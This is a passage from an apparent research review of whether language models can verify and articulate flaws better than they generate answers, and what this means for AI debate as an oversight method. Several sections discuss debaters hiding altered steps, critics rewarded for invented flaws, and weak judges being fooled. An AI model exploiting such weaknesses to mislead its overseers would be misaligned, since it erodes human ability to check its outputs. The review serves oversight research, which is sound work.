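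The choice of measure can decide which verifier looks better. Collot and colleagues describe two judges looking for rule violations in 1,000 outputs, about 8% of which contain one. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless outputs, while Judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. Judge B scores higher on accuracy (90% to 85%) and macro-F1 (71% to 68%), but Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% to 75%).

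Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 because judges in consultancy tend to agree with the proposer, and a judge could score well on accuracy by defaulting to one verdict. Macro-F1 depends on the solve rate, which makes comparisons between different pairs of models less reliable, but this does little harm when they compare debate with consultancy, since the judge sees the same proposer's answers in both.

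Subtracting the solve rate from balanced accuracy brings back the original problem, because random guessing scores 50% and would show a 40-point gap for a model that solves 10% of problems. Balanced accuracy also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Reporting t and f separately would let readers weigh the errors themselves.

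### Which wrong answers the verifier sees

All of these measures depend on f, which depends on which wrong answers the researcher chooses. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". If a model solves 60% of problems and a verifier accepts 80% of correct answers, the absolute gap is 38 points when the verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers and 11 points when it accepts half of them. If the wrong answers are so plausible that the verifier accepts 80% of them too, the gap disappears, and above that rate filtering lowers accuracy.

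Changing the model that wrote the answers can have an effect of this size. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's answers to problems that every model sometimes got wrong. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If both models solved half of the problems and the verifier accepted 90% of their correct answers, keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy by about 24 percentage points for the weaker model and 2 for the stronger one. They found that weak models often contradict themselves, whereas strong models tend to carry an early mistake through consistently, which makes the wrong answer look sound.

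Models can be especially bad at catching their own mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that models that solve more problems also accept more wrong answers from themselves or models in the same family, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifiers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Testing a critic on another family's mistakes may therefore overstate how well it would do against an identical opponent.

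Answers written to deceive are an even harder test. The people who wrote misleading answers for Saunders and colleagues also wrote an honest answer to each question, so a researcher can see how much a verifier's success depends on the writer not trying to hide anything.

Even an accurate average for f can hide a group of wrong answers that judges nearly always accept. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Asking more judges mostly repeats the same mistake here, though it would catch most errors if the judges' mistakes were independent. Debate training could make these wrong answers more common, which would raise f even if the critic did not change.

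## Can models put into words the flaws they detect?

A verifier can score perfectly on any of these measures without naming a single flaw, but the judge in a debate can check a flaw only after a critic names it. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI devised a way to score generation, verification and critique on one scale. On their main task, selecting answers by the models' verdicts gave better answers than selecting them by the models' critiques, and this difference was no smaller for larger models.

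### Tasks and training

The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which a model reads a passage and summarises one aspect of it. Contractors wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web articles. One question asks for the setting of a story about a quiet king who never gives orders. The sample answer describes a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the story is set in a video game, since the king is Steve from Minecraft.

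The contractors also criticised model-written summaries, listing one flaw at a time and rating its severity. They then judged whether the models' critiques were valid. Saunders and colleagues trained five models of differing ability to imitate this work. To get a verdict, they asked a model whether an answer had any flaws and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

Summaries have no objective standard of correctness, so the researchers added four synthetic tasks where a program can check both the answers and the critiques.

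| Task | What the model produces | What a critique has to name |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value |
| 3-SAT | True-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions | A condition that the values fail to satisfy |
| Alphabetising | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order |
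| RACE | Answers to several multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer |

Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where checking a critique is easier than checking the answer. The synthetic results are therefore evidence about whether models can detect and articulate flaws, but not about whether critiques are easier to check than answers.

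### The discriminator-critique gap

Generation, verification and critique are all scored by the quality of the answers they yield. The generation score is the average quality of a single answer. The verification score is the quality of the answer chosen from a pair using the model's verdicts. The critique score is calculated the same way, except that the choice is based on the model's critiques after a contractor or a program has checked them. The discriminator-critique gap is the verification score minus the critique score.

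Verification and critique outperformed generation on every task the models could do at all. If critique had fallen below generation, it would have raised a concern about training that Saunders and colleagues describe: a model might be able to write good answers but unable to explain why worse ones are worse. Training on its critiques would then do little to discourage the worse answers, and the model could learn to write answers that only look good.

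The discriminator-critique gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, and negative for addition, RACE and alphabetising. On summaries it was roughly constant across the five models, because the larger models gave both better verdicts and more helpful critiques of their own summaries. Their critiques were more helpful even though their summaries were harder to fault. Contractors found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' outputs, against less than 15% for the worst. On most of the synthetic tasks the gap may have shrunk with scale, while on RACE the trend was towards a larger gap.

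OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) concludes that the models "know about some problems that they can't or don't articulate". The difference between "can't" and "don't" matters a great deal for debate, because rewarding a critic for winning could teach it to mention flaws it now leaves out, but won't help if it can't express them. These models learned to write critiques like those contractors write, so they may have left out flaws that contractors seldom mention.

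A verifier may also reach better verdicts without having noticed any particular flaw that it could express. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognise a contractor's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to have flaws. A positive gap is therefore weaker evidence of unspoken knowledge on summaries than it would be on a task like 3-SAT, where writing style doesn't help predict whether an answer is correct.

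### Why critique has a small advantage

On three of the synthetic tasks, models did better by criticising answers than by judging them, because a program checks the critiques. A model with only weak evidence that the fourth digit in a sum is wrong can still name that digit. The program confirms the critique and the answer loses if the digit is wrong; otherwise, it dismisses the critique and the answer is unharmed. The program doesn't screen the verifier's judgments in this way, so every false alarm counts against the verifier.

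A critic can pick the right answer more often than a yes-or-no verifier even if it catches fewer errors, provided that a program throws out its false complaints. Suppose, as an invented example, that one of two answers is right and the other wrong. The verifier rejects 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. If it chooses at random when it gives both answers the same verdict, it picks the right answer 65% of the time. The critic names the true error in only 40% of wrong answers, but the program throws out all its false complaints. The critic therefore picks the right answer in those 40% of cases and in half of the rest, or 70% in all.

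Saunders and colleagues consider this a real benefit of having a person in the loop, and a debate judge could provide it too. But a judge may accept a false complaint about a digit, which a program never would, so the negative gaps on the synthetic tasks show how well critique can work with a perfect judge. The researchers also expected the effect to be small for very large models, which should be able to predict whether a person will accept a critique.

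On summaries, contractors who saw eight critiques of each answer chose better than those who saw one, but their choices still seemed worse than those based on the model's own verdicts. Answers chosen using contractors' critique ratings were better with four candidates than with two, but possibly worse with eight than with four. The results were noisy, but they fit the known risk that a larger set of answers is more likely to include one with a flaw the critic misses.

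In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues describe a simple test of debate. For each question, the task was to pick a contractor's honest answer over the misleading one. The test compared the model's direct verdicts with a two-step debate, in which the model wrote several critiques of an answer and counted the best one against it. A model's prediction of how helpful people would find each critique replaced the human judge. Debate's results improved with more critiques but levelled off below those of the direct verdicts.

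This is a negative result for debate, though a limited one. The stand-in judge predicted whether a critique was helpful, not how serious the flaw was, so a valid complaint about a spelling mistake could get an honest answer rejected. Saunders and colleagues add that the contractors' mistakes on this task may have been occasional careless errors, which average out when a model trains on many labels. Debate is supposed to help most where people make the same mistake repeatedly.

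### What incomplete critiques can still do

Incomplete critiques can still help people find more flaws. Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to list every flaw they could find in a summary of a long passage, and showed some of them eight critiques from the best model. Contractors who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% for those who did not see critiques.

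Contractors given a list of ready-made critiques might have accepted bad ones. To check, the researchers used misleading summaries whose writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the list and 27% without it. The writers also judged all the other critiques, and considered 71% valid when contractors had the list and 73% when they didn't.

That is encouraging, but because the share of valid critiques barely changed as the list grew, the number of invalid critiques grew too. The average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which, together with the two percentages, implies that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Invalid critiques do little harm when the goal is to find flaws in a summary that certainly has one, but in a debate about a sound answer, each could mislead the judge.

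Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't settle this. They had no ground truth for summaries, and a misleading critique of a good summary may look just like a good critique of a poor one. When two people compared critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time. The task was also easy, taking people ten minutes at most, so help could make little difference. And because the models weren't trained with reinforcement learning, they were unlikely to write any critique that a contractor wouldn't have written. They also weren't trained to persuade, so the study provides little evidence about critics that have learned to win.

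### Benchmarks that scored only the verdict

Later researchers tested many more models, but often used a looser meaning of "critique". In *CRITICBENCH*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) gave 17 models about 3,800 answers to questions in mathematics, common sense, coding and other areas, and asked whether each answer was right. They based the critique score only on these verdicts, using F1, which combines the share of wrong answers that a model flagged with the share of its flags that were correct.

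On CriticBench, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 86% when the prompt included worked examples, and the next best model scored 64%. A critic that called every answer wrong would have scored about 68%, because about 52% of the answers were wrong. GPT-4's score doesn't show that it found the actual mistakes. Models that solved more of the problems themselves also tended to give better verdicts. But CriticBench measures generation by plain accuracy, so subtracting those scores from the F1 scores would not give a meaningful gap.

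In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people rate the quality of critiques from this benchmark. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but nearly a third of those (26.0% of all critiques) had poor content, even though CriticBench would count them as good. Another 14.6% of all critiques had good content but a wrong verdict. Good content was slightly more common among critiques with a wrong verdict (78%) than among those with a right one (68%), so the verdict was a poor guide to the quality of the content.

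Tang and colleagues propose scoring a critique by whether the model can use it to correct the answer. This suits a model improving its own work but fits debate less well, because a critic can expose a fatal flaw that nobody knows how to repair. A model might also ignore its critique and solve the problem from scratch. The researchers tried to prevent this by adjusting the prompt and checking the outputs.

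### Naming the error that an expert found

A more direct test compares the flaw a model names with one an expert has identified. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets for this test, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar. A model reads a long solution, labels it correct or incorrect, and describes any error. A second model then judges whether that description matches the expert's.

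One of the harder datasets has 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and specialists, most with doctorates, edited them to fool non-experts with internet access. The specialists also marked the step containing the first error. The 2025 results on this dataset were as follows.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Expert's error named | Correct solutions rejected |
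|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 53% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

Every model rejected far more flawed solutions than it could explain. But o3-mini also rejected 45% of the correct solutions (last column), so it probably rejected some of the flawed ones without noticing the real error. Its 34-point difference therefore likely overstates how much it knew but failed to express. The difference was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also rejected the most correct solutions.

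Part of the shortfall arises because it is hard to agree on what the first error is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests of *FindTheFlaws* with newer models, and the best score for naming the error on these science questions rose to 69%. They also showed OpenAI's o3 both the correct and flawed solutions, labelled as such, and asked it for the first error. Even then, its answer matched the expert's only 79% of the time. On a set of mathematics and science theorem questions, the best model scored 87%, close to the 91% that o3 reached when shown both solutions.

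The medical questions are informative because the errors are ones GPT-4 made by itself on difficult exam questions, rather than planted ones. The best model named the clinician's objection in 80% of the flawed answers. A second clinician did so in only 34%, which probably reflects how often doctors disagree as much as how well they find errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that deceptive models, or models trained through debate, may make other kinds of mistakes.

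### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

FindTheFlaws also includes arguments, written by GPT-4, about whether a computer program works. Professional annotators checked these arguments for mistakes. Recchia and colleagues report that the annotators found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments whose verdict on the program was correct. An argument can, for example, be right that a program has a bug but wrong about which line causes it.

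Arguments that reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning are hard to catch. When an argument reached the wrong verdict on the program, the best model in the 2026 tests identified the annotator's objection 77% of the time, and a human expert did so 60% of the time. When the verdict was right but the reasoning was faulty, the model's rate fell to 40% and the expert's to 26%. This is a problem for debate training, because a critic that attacks a bad answer with an invented flaw will often win. The judge ends up with a true conclusion and has little reason to look closer. Training then rewards the critic for inventing flaws, and it may start doing the same to good answers.

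Recent results from chip design are better. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of short hardware designs written in Verilog. One design in each pair worked and the other had a bug, usually a real mistake by a code-writing model. The models reviewed one design at a time. When they correctly called a design buggy, their explanation named the actual defect 94% of the time.

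The average includes one very weak reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, which flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained only 41% of them. GPT-4.1 flagged nearly all the buggy designs, and only eight or nine of its roughly 110 correct detections rested on false technical claims, but it also rejected 59% of the designs that worked. As a critic in a debate, it would satisfy the articulation condition because it could usually name a real bug, but its false objections would put sound answers at risk.

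The 94% may be somewhat too high. Two models did the first round of marking. They were given both designs and the output of the failed simulation, and they accepted explanations that only partly identified the defect. They also rated explanations from their own model family more favourably. A person rechecked the explanations the models had marked as false and agreed with them on 48 out of 50, but did not recheck the accepted ones.

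Wrong reasons are much more common when models judge which of two responses people would prefer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares models' critiques with human ones and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right preference with a flawed critique 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34% and a small model trained for the task 44%. When models solved mathematics problems, they hardly ever combined a right answer with invalid reasoning. A model that guesses between two responses will be right half the time, but it will almost never guess the solution to a mathematics problem. However, some of the "flawed" critiques may only have differed from the human ones, since two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons.

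Training on verdicts alone can encourage the problem. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a verifier rewarded for predicting experts' scores can get full reward on a flawed proof while describing errors that don't exist. The paper addresses this by training another model to check whether the reported errors are real and justify the score. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward that multiplies the score for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so a right verdict with worthless reasons gets no reward. Both methods depend on experts or on human explanations. In debate, the opponent and the judge must catch invented flaws, and a weak judge may fail to do so. In the debate experiments of Elasky and colleagues, reviewers described 30–75% of one weak judge's correct rejections as lucky.

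Some newer tests include a model's stated reason in the score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) checks whether the issue a verifier raises in a proof matches the error that experts marked. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether models detect that an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. A model gets credit only for identifying the document as out of date, not for a vaguer complaint about the content.

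### The comparison on current models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full three-way comparison on current models. CriticBench measures generation and verdicts, but not whether models can name the flaws. FindTheFlaws and RTLReviewBench measure both verdicts and the naming of flaws, but they use solutions written by other models or people and don't compare either ability with generation. It remains an open question whether a current model can explain what is wrong with its own bad answers as well as it can detect that they are bad.

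The comparison would also mean something different now. In 2022 the model gave its verdict as a single probability, without writing any reasoning. Many current models reason at length before they answer, so they may have to put a flaw into words to detect it. Saunders and colleagues foresaw that writing a critique might help a model reach its verdict, which would narrow the gap or reverse it.

Mahmud's experiments show how much the order of verdict and reasoning can matter. By default, the reviewers gave a verdict first and a reason afterwards. In 15 cases, a model gave one verdict and then an explanation that supported the opposite one. Gemma 4, for instance, called a circuit correct and then explained that it computed the wrong logical function. All 15 verdicts were correct when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict. The same change raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points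 for three models that normally gave short answers, mostly because they rejected fewer correct designs. Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the explanation did not help when the verdict still came first.

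## Does the gap grow or shrink as models get stronger?

Debate is meant for models more capable than their judges, so a gap measured on today's models matters only if it persists as models improve. On some tasks, the gap grows with model size by one measure and stays flat by another. It shrinks when developers train a model on its own verdicts, and it is very small in models that already check their work while answering.

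### Gaps in base models

The main evidence that the gap grows comes from Song and colleagues, who tested more than 20 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training in following instructions, which could have confounded the comparison. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged its own answers in up to three ways:

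- In multiple-choice verification, an answer's score is the probability that the model gives to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect".
- In written verification, the model briefly justifies its judgement and then gives a verdict or a mark out of ten.
- In a tournament, the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners go on to the next round.

The main tests were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a harder set from competitions. With written marks out of ten, the relative gap rose with the amount of computation spent on pretraining. Song and colleagues conjecture that each doubling of computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap. The absolute gap showed no such trend. These are their GSM8K results for the Qwen-1.5 family, using written right-or-wrong verdicts:

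| Parameters | Solve rate | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 points | 0.0% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.6 points | 4.5% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.4 points | 8.2% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 4.1 points | 14.1% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.8 points | 7.8% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 3.1 points | 15.3% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 3.6 points | 21.8% |

Part of the rise in the last column would have happened without any improvement in checking, because the relative gap rises with the solve rate. A rough calculation, which treats all the questions as equally hard, suggests how much. The 1.8-billion model's results imply that it accepted correct answers about 1.07 times as readily as wrong ones, for a relative gap of 2%. If the largest model had been no better at telling them apart, its higher solve rate alone would have raised the relative gap to 5%. Its actual relative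 gap, calculated in the same way, was 14%, which implies a ratio of 1.22. (These figures are lower than those in the table, which average the relative gaps of individual questions.)

So the larger model was probably better at checking its own answers, but it was still a poor verifier. About 25% of its answers were wrong before filtering, and 22% of those it accepted were wrong. Debate needs a critic that catches most errors, and the relative gap can rise even when the critic misses most of them.

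Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve their answers by checking them, because these models' gaps were zero or negative with nearly every method. But the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 4.6 points when it kept only the answers it scored highest in multiple-choice verification, while the 72-billion-parameter model gained 2.4. The small model gained less than one point when it had to write a justification.

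*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also describes a threshold below which models check too poorly to improve themselves. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when revising them. Models with 12 billion parameters or more came closer to the results of training with true labels. The paper notes that other researchers have seen models with 1.5 billion parameters improve themselves, so the threshold probably depends on the task and the model family.

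On sudoku the threshold was much higher. Song and colleagues used four-by-four puzzles, which are easy to check by looking for repeated digits. Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained essentially nothing from checking their solutions, while the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. The gap was not reliable even among the largest models. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points, but Llama-3 70B lost 0.8. Song and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained many examples of mathematics being checked but very few of sudoku being checked.

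On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size. The Qwen-2 models' solve rate rose from 6.5% to 41.5% as they got larger, but filtering did not become useful. Scaling up a model therefore doesn't produce a gap on every task.

### Strong and weak verifiers

When a model judges its own answers, making it larger changes both the verifier and the answers. Song and colleagues separated these effects by having models of different sizes judge one another's answers. The table below gives the change in accuracy on GSM8K, in percentage points, when Qwen-2 models used multiple-choice verification and kept only the highest-scoring answers to each question.

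| Model answering (solve rate) | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (26%) | +3.4 | +8.4 | +13.4 | +24.9 |
| 1.5B (49%) | +5.2 | +5.3 | +11.8 | +21.6 |
| 7B (76%) | +4.9 | +5.3 | +4.7 | +11.5 |
| 72B (82%) | −4.1 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.4 |

The largest gain, about 25 points, came from the strongest model checking the weakest. A debate judge is weaker than the debaters, so its position is closer to that of the 0.5-billion model checking the 72-billion model. Filtering by the small model's scores lowered accuracy by about 4 points, which is worse than choosing an answer at random. Using its written marks lowered accuracy by 3 points. In the Llama-2 family, the smallest model's verdicts on the largest model's answers made almost no difference.

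These losses show why a weak verifier would need a critic. They aren't evidence against debate, because the verifier had no critic to help it. A debater's opponent should be about as strong as the debater, so the critic corresponds to the 72-billion-parameter model checking its own answers. That model gained only 2.4 points, but its result was 6.5 points better than the one with the smallest verifier. In this example, the critic does have information that the judge lacks.

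The same 72-billion verifier gained 11.5 points on the 7-billion model's answers. The difference in solve rates, 76% against 82%, is too small to explain this. If we again assume the questions were equally hard, the 72-billion model was about 2.2 times as likely to keep a correct answer as a wrong one when checking the smaller model, but only 1.2 times as likely when checking itself. Its usefulness fell most sharply when it checked its own answers, which is the case that matters most when one model plays both sides of a debate.

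### Hard problems and strong answers

Zhou and colleagues studied separately how a problem's difficulty and the strength of the model answering it affect verification. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o both answer problems and check answers on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about written passages. The verifiers reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

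On harder problems, verifiers rejected more correct answers, but the number of wrong answers they caught did not change consistently. One likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one example, two people have identical bags of five differently coloured balls. One moves a random ball into the other's bag, and the other then moves a random ball back. Asked for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents, a small model correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

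This is a problem for the asymmetry condition, because people would want to use debate mainly on hard questions. A critic that makes the same kind of mistake might sincerely attack a sound answer, and the judge would be no better able to answer the question.

The strength of the answering model mainly affected which errors verifiers caught. In all three subjects, nearly every verifier caught fewer errors from stronger models, as in the earlier mathematics example. Two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length also caught fewer, though the drop was smaller. Unlike the other verifiers, they caught more errors on easier problems.

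A stronger verifier did not always help. Verifiers' balanced accuracy rose steadily with their own problem-solving ability on problems of medium difficulty, but levelled off at about 65% on hard mathematics problems. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also narrowed when the answers came from the strong Qwen2.5-72B, because both verifiers missed more of its errors. If Qwen2.5-7B were the judge and GPT-4o the critic, the critic could add the least when the answers came from the strongest model.

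Filtering helped weaker models most. On one group of fairly easy mathematics problems, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model led the 9-billion version by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and by 2.5 points afterward. This is useful for making cheap models perform more like expensive ones, but debate has to work on the stronger models' answers.

### Models that check as they go

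Models trained to reason gain even less from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing this way. Across 21 models trained further after pretraining, those that solved more problems did not gain more from checking themselves.

This result is compatible with the rising relative gap that Song and colleagues found. Lu and colleagues measured something close to the absolute gap, which did not rise in Song and colleagues' study either. The two studies also used different models. When Song and colleagues tested versions trained to follow instructions, the rising trend disappeared in two Qwen families but remained in Llama-2, where they had only three models to compare.

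Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have little to gain from a second check because they already check their work while solving a problem. The researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that the checks worked, but if the checks did work, the errors left in the final answers are ones the model had already missed.

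A comparison of Qwen models before and after this further training supports the explanation. Training made the models better at solving problems and more useful as verifiers overall. They gained less from checking their own answers but more from checking those of other model families. A critic from another family might therefore find errors that an identical opponent would miss, but the developer would then have to make sure that the two debaters were about equally strong.

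### Training on the model's own verdicts

Developers can also shrink the gap deliberately by having a model write many answers, training it on the ones it accepts, and repeating the process. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. On GSM8K the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. With multiple-choice verification, it was almost gone after one round.

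The gap can vanish while many answers are still wrong. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 answers are correct, 20 contain errors that it always notices, and 20 contain errors that it never notices. Filtering out the 20 answers with errors it notices raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, a gap of 15 points. If the model then learns to write only the kinds of answers it accepted, its accuracy is 75% without filtering. Filtering again removes nothing, so the gap is zero, but a quarter of the answers are still wrong.

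Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process sharpening. Training a model on its own output can't add information that the model didn't have. What it can do is make the model readily produce answers that it could already recognise as good. If r(y | x) is the score that the original model gives to answer y to question x, the sharpened model's answer is approximately

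argmax over y of r(y | x),

which is the answer that the original model would have rated highest.

The simplest score they consider is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole answer. A model can easily calculate this for an answer it is shown, but finding the most probable answer can be extremely hard. A long answer involves hundreds of word choices, and choosing the likeliest word each time can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the model starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time, and that "A" has two equally likely continuations while "B" has only one. Choosing "A" gives an answer with a probability of 30%, while the answer starting with "B" has a probability of 40%.

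Huang and colleagues had seven models write 50 answers to each question, then kept the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across six tasks, this often gave better answers than choosing the most likely next word at each step. Training some of the models on the selected answers preserved part of the gain. But a model that almost never writes a good answer will rarely have one to select. Their theory suggests that reinforcement learning can sometimes overcome this limit by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

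*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) describes the shrinking gap with equations that assume self-training improves solving at a faster rate, α, than it improves verification, β. The gap then approaches a limit, and its distance from that limit halves every ln 2 / (k(α − β)) units of time, where k is a constant. A larger initial gap leads to a better final solver. Because the equations assume that solving improves faster, they are not separate evidence that the gap must shrink.

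If the gap closes, so that a model can no longer improve its answers by checking them, a debate critic that is a copy of the same model is unlikely to notice the honest mistakes that remain, unless debate training makes it a better critic. It might still notice deliberate lies, which tests on sincere answers don't include.

Self-training can also make the remaining errors more common. After several rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model in Song and colleagues' study was more likely to be right on a single attempt, but less likely to produce at least one correct answer in many attempts, because it had settled on a wrong answer to some questions. Filtering answers using the known solutions prevented this, but using the 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier did not, because the smaller model learned to repeat wrong answers that the larger one accepted. A debate judge who makes consistent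 mistakes could have the same effect, and debate's advantage would depend on the critic learning to expose the wrong answers the judge would otherwise accept.

### Measurements on 2026 models

Davidson and colleagues measured the gap in models released in 2026, but only for facts. They asked about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. To test verification, they showed each model the correct value and an altered one in separate questions. The table gives average results with the models set to low reasoning effort.

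| Model | Correct answers produced | Correct verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 points |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 33 points |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | 39 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 points |

The larger models were better than GPT 5.4 Nano at verifying answers, which is what a critic needs, and their advantage in producing answers was even greater. The gap between verification and generation therefore appears to shrink as models get stronger. But Nano's 39-point gap arises only because it produced no correct answers, often refusing to answer at all. Its verdicts were less accurate than guessing, which would be correct 50% of the time.

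More reasoning did not help much with these facts. GPT 5.4 produced the same share of correct answers at medium reasoning effort as at low. At medium effort, it accepted more true statements (90%, up from 82%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%, down from 64%).

The gap also depends on how much a model's training data covers an event. With very little coverage, models could neither produce nor verify the fact. With more, they could verify it but not produce it, and with enough they could do both, so the gap opened and then closed. For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score only half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If two people disagreed about such a score and one was right, it would accept only the right claim about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2%. In Davidson and colleagues' training experiments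 on smaller models, later training on unrelated facts could reopen a closed gap, because the models lost the ability to produce a fact sooner than the ability to recognise it.

There seem to be no comparable published results across model sizes for the leading 2026 models on mathematics or other reasoning tasks, although Elasky and colleagues measured the gaps of the debaters in their own experiments. Developers disclose little about how they train these models, so it is hard for outsiders to plot the gap against pretraining computation as Song and colleagues did. Researchers would also need problems harder than those in GSM8K, because a model that gets nearly every answer right makes too few mistakes to test a verifier.

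## On which tasks does the gap vanish or reverse?

Several studies report that models judge answers less accurately than they produce them. Some of these reversals are a problem for debate because the models fail to recognise errors that a critic would need to catch. Others arise because the studies compared models with people, or because the models made so few errors that checking could improve the results only slightly.

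### The Generative AI Paradox

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without learning to understand it, whereas people usually need the understanding first. They stated the hypothesis as a comparison with people. If g is a score for producing and u is a score for understanding, the paradox holds for a task t when

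g(human, t) = g(model, t) implies u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε,

where ε is a margin large enough to matter. In other words, a person who produced work as good as the model's would understand it better than the model does.

"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. For generation, crowd workers judged whether the models' responses were correct. For understanding, the models picked the correct response from a list. On ten datasets, at least one model beat people at producing responses but did worse than people at picking them. Both models did so on seven.

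GPT-4 did much worse when the wrong options were subtle. When it had to pick the right summary of a news article, it was correct 100% of the time if the other options were plainly off topic and 19% of the time if they were close to the truth. People did about equally well in both cases. GPT-4 was also often wrong about its own writing. For example, it wrote a story in which friends spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one design.

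These results don't show a negative generator-verifier gap. The paradox requires only that a model judge worse than people, and a model can do that while judging better than it produces. In the image experiments, for example, models that matched captions to pictures did worse than people but were more accurate than the image generator was at drawing what a caption described.

The standards for the two language scores also differed. A written response passed if workers found it acceptable, and an open-ended question can have many acceptable responses. A choice from the list counted only if it matched the single correct option. The 19% score on subtle summaries is still a reason for concern about debate, because a dishonest debater would choose an answer that is close to the truth.

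*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al.) tested four models on trivia questions and found that they were worse at evaluating answers than at giving them. Sometimes a model correctly evaluated an answer to a question it could not answer itself. The paper treats this as a reason to distrust the verdict, since the model seems to lack the knowledge to support it. But a model would behave the same way if it could recognise a fact without being able to recall it.

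### When verification is less accurate than solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports that models from several families were often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems.

The paper describes two weaknesses. Models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small, local errors in otherwise correct solutions. The second weakness resembles GPT-4's trouble with subtle summaries and is more serious for debate, because a single altered step can make a whole argument false and training would reward a debater for hiding that step well.

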